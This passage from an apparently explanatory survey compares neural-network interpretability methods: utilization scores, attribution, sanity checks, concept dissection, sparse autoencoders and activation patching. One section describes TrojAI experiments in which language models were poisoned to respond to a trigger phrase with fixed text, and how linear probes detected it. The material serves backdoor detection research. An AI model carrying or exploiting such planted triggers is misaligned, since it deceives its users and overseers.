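The simplest control for utilization would use random classes. A tester would pool the pictures of two signs, split them at random into two groups, and compute a score for each group. Repeating this many times would show how large a difference arises by chance, without retraining the network. But the test is probably too easy to pass, because with millions of recordings in each group, random groups would get almost identical scores. Any consistent difference between the pictures of the two signs, such as more sky behind one sign, would then look significant.

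A stricter control would split pictures of the same sign by a property that should not affect the label, such as background brightness. The score difference between two signs, minus the score difference between bright and dark backgrounds, would give a kind of selectivity. If the result were near zero or negative, the score would depend on the background at least as much as on the sign. This is a real possibility because the differences NIST measured between signs were small. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on NIST's scores.

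The nearest published result concerns random training labels. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on handwritten digits and made some of the labels random. They then drew straight lines through input space, each passing through the all-zero input and a digit, and counted the activation regions that each line crossed. An activation region is a set of inputs that turn on the same neurons.

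Their theory predicts that a network with random weights has about 96 regions per line, one for each neuron. Training changed the count by no more than a small factor, and memorizing random labels raised it only slightly. If utilization scores behaved the same way, they would come close to failing both randomization tests, because an untrained network, a properly trained one and one that had memorized random labels would all get similar scores.

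This result shows that a count of on/off patterns can depend mainly on the number of neurons, even in a network that has learned its task well. It does not transfer directly, because most points on these lines are not pictures that anyone would give the network, and Hanin and Rolnick did not compare classes or measure how evenly real pictures were spread over the regions.

### Linear probes in the TrojAI programme

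The TrojAI programme, which included the utilization work, also tried linear probes on language models poisoned to respond to a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed text. The researchers trained 209 models for this round and analysed the first 40, fitting probes separately for each planted behaviour.

For each behaviour, they took texts from a collection of questions and answers, cut each one off at a random point, and added the trigger to the end of half of them. They recorded the last token's activations after every block of layers, and counted the planted behaviour as active if the text contained the trigger and the model produced the planted response within the next 50 tokens. The probe's direction was the average activation for active cases minus the average for all other cases.

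A probe could succeed here just by recognizing the last word of the trigger, so the researchers prepared a second set of clean texts that ended with that word but lacked the rest of the trigger. On these texts, the probes did no better than guessing before the first block, where the activations represent only the individual token. In later layers, they did as well as they had with the first set.

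At the best layer for each behaviour, the average AUC on held-out texts was 0.935 and the median was 0.993, with either set of clean texts. These figures are slightly optimistic because the best layer was chosen on the same texts. Performance mostly levelled off after the fourth block. It depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average AUC was 0.998 when they had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

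Oikarinen and colleagues found that some measures, including AUC, can stay almost the same after massive changes to the labels. If 1 input in 100 contained a trigger, deleting half of the trigger labels would lower a perfect probe's AUC only from 1 to about 0.997. This problem is smaller for the TrojAI texts, because about half of them contained the trigger. However, the reported figures do not show how many false alarms a probe would raise in normal use, where triggers are rare.

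These results are stronger than anything published for utilization, but the two methods did different jobs:

| | Utilization scores | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Models | image classifiers | language models |
| Purpose | tell poisoned models from clean ones | tell when a known planted behaviour is active |
| Knowledge of the trigger | not needed to compare fingerprints | needed to label the texts |
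| Models compared | 4 whole fingerprints | 40 poisoned models |
| Published accuracy | none | average AUC of 0.935 |

A buyer who suspects that a model is poisoned could compute a fingerprint without knowing the trigger, but would need the trigger to train these probes. The AUC of 0.935 therefore does not mean that probes are better at finding poisoned models, and it cannot be compared with a 2.4-point drop in normalized entropy.

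The probe experiments also have the same two gaps as the utilization studies. The researchers did not fit probes to clean models that received the same trigger phrases. A clean language model also represents the words it has just read, so a probe might detect the phrase there almost as well, even though the phrase doesn't trigger the planted response. The researchers also did not remove the probe's direction to see whether the planted response disappeared.

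To compare utilization measures with probing directly, a tester would apply both to the same layer of a clean and a poisoned ResNet101, using the same batches of stop signs with and without the Kelvin filter. The tester would then compare how much better each method separates filtered from unfiltered batches in the poisoned model than in the clean one. The tester could also remove the probe's direction from the poisoned model and check whether the model labels the filtered signs "stop" again.

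## Comparison with attribution

Utilization scores and probes both need a batch of inputs, whereas attribution starts from one picture and one output of the network. It scores each part of the picture, or each unit, by how much that part or unit contributed to the output. The NIST paper *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* distinguishes its method from saliency maps, the best-known form of attribution. The method analyses the states themselves instead of projecting activations back onto the picture.

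### Dividing an output among the inputs

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient, the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the clean stop sign in sunlight (*r* = 0.9, *o* = 0.8), both neurons of the invented classifier fire and the stop score is *r* + 3*o* − 2, so the gradient is 1 for redness and 3 for outline.

These numbers describe small changes around this sign, but they do not divide up its stop score of 1.3. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.9 and 2.4, which add up to 3.3. The gradient can also be zero for an input that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Raising *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat above *x* = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero.

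Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline that represents the absence of its features, such as a black picture. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_*i* = (*x_i* − *b_i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x_i* d*t*

Here *F* is the output, *x* the input, *b* the baseline, and *t* the position along the line, from 0 to 1. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*), a property called completeness.

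For the sunlit stop sign, take *r* = *o* = 0 as the baseline, where the stop score is zero. Neuron B fires along the whole line, but A fires only once *r* + *o* exceeds 1:

| Part of the line | Share of the line | Gradient for *r* | Gradient for *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B fires | 0.588 | −1 | 1 |
| Both fire | 0.412 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | | −0.176 | 1.824 |

Multiplying the averages by 0.9 and 0.8 gives −0.16 for redness and 1.46 for outline, which add up to 1.3. Real networks are too complicated to integrate exactly, so a program adds up gradients at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 points.

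The choice of baseline determines what the scores measure. Suppose the first stickered sign (*r* = 0.6, *o* = 0.3) would have had an outline of 0.8 without its sticker. The sticker then changed the yield score's lead over the stop score from −0.8 to 0.6. With the clean sign as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns all of this 1.4 change to the outline and nothing to redness. With the all-zero baseline, it assigns 1.2 to redness and −0.6 to the outline. An investigator who wants to know what the sticker did needs the clean sign as the baseline.

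Utilization scores do not show which part of a sign changed the classifier's output, or in which direction. Negating the weights of the classifier's last layer switches every attribution between positive and negative but leaves the hidden layer's utilization unchanged.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same attributions. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the function the network computes. Utilization does not, since shifting a channel's bias and correcting for it in the next step can change the score without changing any output.

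Such requirements do not single out one correct method. Consider the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to *x*₁, while the Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can change, assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain requirements, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples. The paper offers four new sets of requirements, each of which uniquely identifies integrated gradients.

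Grad-CAM makes a coarse map of the regions of a picture that raised the class score, instead of scoring individual pixels. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, it averages the gradient of the class score over the channel's grid. It then multiplies the channel's activations by this average, adds up the channels at each grid position, and sets negative sums to zero. Suppose the averages for two channels are 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their activations are 2 and 1 gets 0.8. A position where they are 0 and 3 has a sum of −0.6, so it gets zero.

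### Which methods passed

The two tests that the NIST researchers named but did not run come from Adebayo and colleagues, who applied them to these methods and several others. For the weight test, they randomized the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages from the output back to the input. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and used these for the label test.

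| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | map changed | map changed |
| Grad-CAM | map changed | map changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients | signs changed, but the object stayed visible | signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | map hardly changed | map still covered most of the digit |

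Guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient, except that it discards negative values at each rectifying step on the way back to the picture. Its maps are sharp and attractive, but they resemble the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, failed the weight test too.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. In the map for a picture of a bird, the bird's shape was still recognizable after they randomized several blocks of the network. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Both results follow from the formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero in any network and bright ones stand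 out. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that the method passes if the test uses signed scores.

### Objections and repairs

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that the test images can make a good method look bad. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well do the same. In that case, we can't judge the method by how similar the two maps are.

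They designed tasks in which the correct map differs from one that highlights every object. In one task, the pictures contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, both to 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random networks, so it passed.

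The evidence is mainly example maps and covers only the weight test. It shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned, but it does not justify trusting the method's maps of ordinary photographs, which were almost the same for trained and random networks.

Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with another test of faithfulness. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they blurred the regions that a method scored highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is an imperfect standard because it gives the network unfamiliar pictures. But the two tests can't both rank the methods correctly by faithfulness.

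Binder and colleagues found two further reasons why a faithful map may change little after randomization. ResNets contain skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When they randomized one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

The second reason is that large activations tend to remain important when the weights above them are random. For example, one group of activations may be at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the strong group contributes positively to a neuron in the next layer, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it in only about 3 per cent of random draws of the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects an explanation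 at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT compares the complexity of the explanation before and after randomization, which avoids the biased similarity measures.

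Researchers still use the original test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports rank correlations after shuffling the weights of four layers from the top down, from the bottom up, and one at a time. Eleven of the twelve correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.30, but shuffling only the fourth layer left a correlation of 0.92, an exception that an average over the twelve would have hidden.

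### A limit on what attributions reveal

Making the sunlit stop sign slightly redder would raise its stop score, because the plain gradient for redness at this sign is 1. Integrated gradients nevertheless gives redness a score of −0.16, because it attributes the change in the stop score from the baseline, which need not match the effect of a small further change.

The gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, while another rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both, but raising the input slightly above 1 would increase the first function's output and decrease the second's.

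Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is for neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly on changed inputs.

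The theorem concerns what the scores guarantee for every model in the class, so a particular trained network may still behave regularly enough for its attributions to be a good guide. The theorem also doesn't contradict completeness, so the scores still correctly divide up the change from the baseline. It doesn't apply to utilization, because utilization scores are not complete, but this is no advantage, since hidden scores cannot be used to predict which way an output will move either.

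### Attribution to units

Attribution can also divide an output among the units of a network, which makes it more similar to utilization. Dabounou and Baazzouz credit Dhamdhere and colleagues (2019) with neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to single neurons. At each point on the line from the baseline to the input, conductance multiplies how fast the neuron's activation changes by how strongly the output depends on that activation, then adds up the products.

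In the invented classifier, the outputs depend on A and B through fixed weights, so a neuron's conductance is its weight times its total change in activation. When the sticker reduced the outline from 0.8 to 0.3, A fell from 0.4 to 0 and B rose from 0 to 0.3. The yield score's lead over the stop score is 2B − 2A:

| Neuron | Change in activation | Contribution to the yield score's lead |
|---|---|---|
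| A | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 1.4 |

The engineer's count of states could not provide this breakdown, which also suggests an intervention. Setting A back to 0.4 gives a stop score of 0.5 and a yield score of 0.3, so the label returns to "stop". The idle neuron D could raise or lower the count of states, but its conductance is zero because no output depends on it. Dabounou and Baazzouz's version of conductance for whole layers loses this advantage because it leaves out how the output depends on the activation.

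Attribution graphs apply the idea to large language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced parts of a model with a more interpretable substitute made of features that are mostly inactive. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to other features and to the next token. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the graph for a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas has a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

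Such a graph is much closer to a reason for one decision than a count of active features is. But the substitute does not reproduce the model exactly, so a graph may describe a calculation the original model does not perform. The researchers also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Mueller and colleagues (2025) developed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on common tasks. In one of its two tracks, a method selects a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that should be enough to perform a task. The researchers disable everything else and calculate

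faithfulness = (circuit's performance − empty circuit's performance) / (full model's performance − empty circuit's performance)

If the three performances are 3, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of many sizes. One metric is the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when small circuits perform well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which measures how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour. A circuit that performs better than the full model improves the first metric but worsens the second. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best in this track.

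The same comparison could test utilization. A tester would keep the channels with the highest on/off entropy, gradually add more in descending order of entropy, and plot the curve. If it rose no faster than the curve for randomly chosen channels, that would be direct evidence against the premise that heavily used units affect the output.

### Applying the weight test to class encodings

The weight test needs some changes before it can be applied to utilization, because a shared limit on normalized entropy would make raw class encodings from trained and random networks look alike. The number of pictures sets this limit, which falls sharply towards the end of ResNet101. The scores of both kinds of network would therefore probably decline together and correlate strongly.

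The tester should therefore subtract the average score of all classes from each class's score at every measuring point, which removes what the classes have in common. Suppose three signs score 33.0, 33.2 and 33.6 per cent in a trained network and 28.1, 28.4 and 28.9 in a random one. The averages are almost five points apart, but the differences from the average are −0.27, −0.07 and 0.33 in the trained network and −0.37, −0.07 and 0.43 in the random one. The classes differ in nearly the same way in both networks, so the pictures could account for the pattern.

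A full test on the ResNet101 with 75 signs would have these steps:

1. Compute the class encodings of the trained network, measuring only after the rectifying steps.
2. Retrain the network from new random weights and compute the encodings again on the same pictures.
3. Do the same for twenty untrained networks with different random weights. Their normalization steps need means and spreads calculated from the pictures, because unsuitable values could leave many channels always on or always off.
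4. At each measuring point, correlate the 75 class differences of the trained network with those of each other network.

If training made no difference, the retrained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of matching the trained one better than all twenty untrained networks did. A tester who looks at many measuring points has to correct for the number of points or combine them into one result beforehand.

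| Correlation with the retrained network | Correlation with the untrained networks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | the pictures or the network's design account for most of the class differences |
| high | low | the class differences depend on what training produces |
| low | low | the class differences vary with the starting weights, and the test is inconclusive |

The comparison with a retrained network addresses Binder and colleagues' objection about noise. Without it, random numbers would pass the test, because they would also correlate poorly with the untrained networks' scores.

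Randomizing layer after layer, starting at the input, would show where any dependence on training arises. Randomizing single convolutions would be a weaker test in ResNet101, because skip connections carry much of the earlier layers' output around them.

Measuring the twenty untrained networks would take about 34 hours at the rate the NIST researchers reported for 15 per cent of the pictures and all 286 measuring points. Measuring only after the rectifying steps might reduce this to about 10 hours.

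### Applying the label test

The label test requires several networks that have memorized shuffled labels. The tester should take their encodings from new pictures and must group the pictures by the sign shown. Grouping by predicted label, as in NIST's formal definition, would mix all the signs in every group and automatically remove the class differences.

If these networks show the same class differences as the normally trained ones, the scores fail the test. If the differences change, memorization may still be the cause.

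A test modeled on Yona and Greenfeld's pictures with two objects could reduce this doubt. The road scenes behind the NIST signs come from several video collections. A tester could use the same pictures to train one network to identify the sign and another to identify the collection. Both networks would have a real rule to learn, so memorization would be less likely to explain any difference between their encodings. A score should differ between the two networks if it reflects how a network processes signs, but not if it reflects only the pictures.

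### What an untrained network already scores

An untrained network still produces many states. Adebayo and colleagues show why by analyzing a single convolutional layer with a random filter. The filter covers 3 × 3 pixels, and its on/off marks determine the gradient at each pixel. On a uniform grey surface, the filter's output is the brightness times the sum of its weights, so the mark is the same for every shade of grey. At an edge, the mark also depends on the edge's direction and the brightness on either side.

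With 64 random filters instead of one, all the even surfaces in a grey picture would share one state, while edges and textures would produce many. A sign in front of trees would therefore get a higher utilization score than the same sign in front of a clear sky, even in an untrained network. Colour would add more variety. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an explanation that ignores the trained weights may still be useful, but only for questions that depend only on the network's design.

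A score of 33 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose twenty untrained networks average 34.5 per cent on the same pictures at the same measuring point, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The trained network's score would then be three standard deviations below the untrained average, and training would have made the layer's responses less varied. If the untrained average were 33.1 per cent instead, the score would show no sign of training.

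The same baseline would help interpret the poisoned model's result, where the Kelvin filter lowered the score from 33 to 30.6 per cent. If untrained networks' scores fell by an average of 2 points between the same two batches of pictures, the planted behaviour could explain at most a small part of the poisoned model's drop. If their scores did not fall, the filter's effect on the pictures alone would be a less likely cause. The tester would still need a clean trained model as a control.

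## Comparison with activation-based methods

Activation-based methods start from a unit inside the network and look for the inputs that make it respond, whereas attribution works back from an output. The result is a description, such as "this channel responds to sky", rather than a utilization score. A researcher can compare the description with pictures and test it by changing the channel's output.

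### Matching a channel to a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the channels of image networks with Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of the labels apply to particular pixels, so each concept has a mask that shows where it appears. The method has four steps:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the channel's grid of activations for each one.
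2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all grid positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the mask and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the mask for each concept and keep the concept that fits best.

The measure of fit is the intersection over union, or overlap score:

overlap score = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

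Suppose a channel marks 8 pixels in one picture, and 6 of them are among the picture's 10 sky pixels. In a second picture, it marks 2 pixels and misses all 20 sky pixels. The method adds up the overlap and the union across all pictures before dividing, so the score is 6/(12 + 22), or 0.18. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. This cutoff is stricter than it seems, because the high threshold for marking pixels limits the score. If sky covers 10 per cent of the pixels and the channel marks 0.5 per cent, even perfectly placed marks score only 0.05.

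Human raters checked descriptions of channels that people had found interpretable in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They accepted 71 per cent of the method's descriptions in the last convolutional layer and 37 per cent in the first. In the same layers, they accepted 91 and 82 per cent of the descriptions written by people.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are special. They replaced the 256 channels of one AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which a later step could undo exactly. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The meaning of single channels therefore depends on how training arranged the layer, and a network could classify equally well without that arrangement. On/off marks depend on it too, so mixing the channels could also change a utilization score without changing any label.

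### A threshold at the top or at zero

On a grid of 56 × 56 positions, Network Dissection's threshold marks about 16 positions per picture on average, while NIST's marks every position with a positive activation. If a tester used Network Dissection's threshold to compute states, each channel would be on in 0.5 per cent of the recordings and have an entropy of 0.045 bits. The layer's normalized entropy on the pictures used to set the thresholds could then be at most 4.5 per cent, whatever the network had learned.

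A high threshold makes a channel easier to describe, but it ignores most of the channel's activity. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect this activity accounts for. They fixed each channel of a ResNet-50 at zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss (a measure of error) for every picture in the ImageNet validation set. They then ranked the pictures by how strongly they activated the channel:

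| Pictures included | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 pictures) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 100 pictures have over seven times their proportional share of the effect, but almost all of the effect comes from other pictures. The total adds up the size of every change in loss, including many slight ones that never altered a label. The figures therefore describe a channel's general influence better than its role in deciding labels.

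A channel can also respond to something different at lower activations. One channel in the last group of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that a very high threshold can make a layer look uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower activations.

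Given these findings, one advantage of a threshold at zero is that it keeps weak responses. But a utilization score still does not show which pictures cause the responses.

### Removing channels that match concepts

A channel that responds to snow may have no influence on whether the network recognizes a ski resort. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this in a VGG-16 network that recognizes 365 kinds of place. For each kind of place, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone hurt recognition. They then removed groups of channels and tested the network on other pictures, without retraining it. For a single kind of place, the network had to tell it from all the others, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

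| Channels left in place | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy on all 365 places |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern held for the other places. Removing the 20 most important channels for a place lowered accuracy on that place to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

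This is strong evidence that a few channels in the layer support each class. The evidence for the descriptions is less direct, because the researchers chose channels by how much damage removing them caused and looked at their concepts afterwards. They did find that channels important to many classes matched concepts more closely than channels important to one class or none.

This result is a problem for measures that score a whole layer. A state of this layer covers 512 channels, and 492 of them hardly matter for recognizing a ski resort, so the layer's utilization on pictures of ski resorts would mostly reflect how those 492 channels vary.

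The same researchers changed channels in networks that generate pictures, where the effect is visible. Turning off 20 tree channels in a network that generates pictures of churches removed more than half of the tree area and revealed the parts of buildings behind the trees. Turning on 20 door channels could change a window into a door, but it did not put a door in the sky. The channels therefore influence the picture, but the result also depends on the surrounding activations.

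### Single neurons or directions

A network can also spread a concept over many neurons, and descriptions of single neurons will then miss it. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. Each component is a weighted mixture of neurons. In most layers of AlexNet, removing the components with the highest variance lowered accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance. Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of such networks should not be based on neurons.

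Some of this difference follows from how components are defined. If two neurons always have the same activation, one component contains all of their variation, and removing it disables both, whereas removing one neuron leaves the other intact. In general, removing the first ten components takes away at least as much of the layer's variance as removing any ten neurons. The experiment shows that components describe a layer more compactly than neurons do, but not that the network uses each component as a unit.

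It also doesn't contradict the result for mixed channels in AlexNet, because that experiment used random mixtures and this one used mixtures chosen from the data. Some chosen directions have a clear meaning. In an earlier paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues looked for statistically independent directions in the first two layers of another image classifier. They found all seven properties they expected, including the angle of edges and the contrast between green and red. They judged this by looking at generated pictures, and they acknowledge the risk of seeing what they expected.

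### Checking the descriptions

A description of a neuron can be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. It is active on three of six pictures (dog, cat, dog) and inactive on the others (bear, monkey, flamingo). Three common measures rate possible descriptions as follows:

| Description | Recall: share of active pictures that fit it | Precision: share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap score |
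|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot tell "pet" from "dog". Only the overlap score singles out the correct description.

Two sanity checks apply this idea. The Missing Labels Test randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, and the Extra Labels Test adds random labels until there are about twice as many. Either change should lower the score of a correct description. A measure passes if its score falls for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

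Of 18 measures, 5 passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, the overlap score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell in the Extra Labels Test. Researchers often in effect measure recall, by showing people only the pictures that activate a neuron most and asking whether a description fits them. AUC and balanced accuracy also failed to penalize descriptions that were too broad. Precision and the difference in mean activation failed to penalize descriptions that were too narrow, and plain accuracy failed both tests. Most failures occurred when a concept was rare, because adding or deleting a few labels then barely changes the measure.

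Network Dissection's overlap score passes the tests, but passing is only a minimum requirement, and the tests cover only the link from the input to the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) notes that evaluating descriptions of a neuron's effect on the output will require different methods.

A utilization score includes no description, but a tester could check whether it changes when class labels are wrong. The "parent and child" and "give way" signs scored 33.2 and 33.6 per cent in the 64-channel ResNet101 layer. If half of a batch of 2,500 "give way" signs were really "parent and child" signs, there would be half as many pictures of each sign. Halving the number of pictures lowers a sign's entropy by about 0.91 bits if this layer follows the model's average curve, and combining two equal halves that share no states adds 1 bit. The batch's entropy would therefore be only 0.09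 bits out of 64 above the average for the two signs. Its score would be about 33.5 per cent, which is between the two signs' normal scores, even though half of the labels were wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z_m d_m*

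Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a direction that represents a feature, and each *z* measures how active that feature is. Training reduces the difference between the two sides while keeping most of the *z* values at zero. There can be more features than neurons. For example, in a layer of two neurons, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) could represent three features, and the activations (1.4, 1.4) would be 2 times the third direction.

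To find out what a feature means, researchers usually have a language model describe the texts that activate it, then check whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance and trained new autoencoders on the resulting activations. In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. Scores were near chance only in a control where a word's starting activations were randomly generated again each time it occurred.

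Other evidence is more favourable to sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between the scores of trained and random networks in the smallest models. They also cite earlier work in which the scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas those from trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. A random network preserves much of the structure of its input text, so an autoencoder may describe the network correctly without finding anything learned.

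This difference appeared in an entropy measure of how evenly a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. The entropy rose from layer to layer only in the trained models. However, the noise control also had high entropy, so a high value alone does not mean that a feature is abstract.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. In some versions they froze either the feature directions or the weights that decide when a feature is active at random values. In another, each direction could move only a limited distance from its random start. Their summary figures for these baselines are close to those for normal autoencoders:

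| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are less random than they may sound. The limited directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, but this left considerable room for learning, since they could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point.

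An experiment on artificial data avoids this objection because the correct features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one popular type of autoencoder reconstructed about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 features. Another type recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, the second type recovered 43 per cent and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

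A count of states keeps far less information than an autoencoder's features do, and it needs the same comparison with random networks.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, which Huang and Chang used in their shape-counting experiment, copies a unit's activation from one input into the run for another and lets the rest of the calculation continue. In the invented sign classifier, take the clean stop sign in sunlight as the source (A = 0.7, B = 0.1) and copy its activations into the run for the yield sign (A = 0, B = 0.4):

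| Copied from the stop sign | A | B | Stop score | Yield score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | yield |
| Neuron A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | stop |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | yield |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | stop |

Copying A alone changes the label, unlike copying B, so the network treats these two signs differently because of the difference in A.

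Patching copies values that the network actually produces, so it disturbs the network less than setting a neuron to zero. But the combination of values may still be one the network would never produce. For A to be 0.7 while B is 0.4, a sign would need a redness of 1.05, and the scale ends at 1.

Researchers can test a description in a similar way by replacing a neuron's activation with the value the description predicts. Oikarinen and Weng compare the resulting change in loss with the change from using the neuron's average activation. Suppose the loss for a picture is normally 0.5. If it rises to 0.9 with the average and 0.6 with the prediction, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. Their own descriptions, which combine several concepts with different weights, scored more than three times as high as earlier descriptions.

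Testers can't patch a count, because it gives no value to copy into a single run, but they can switch on or off the particular neurons that a state identifies.

### Grouping pictures by shared states

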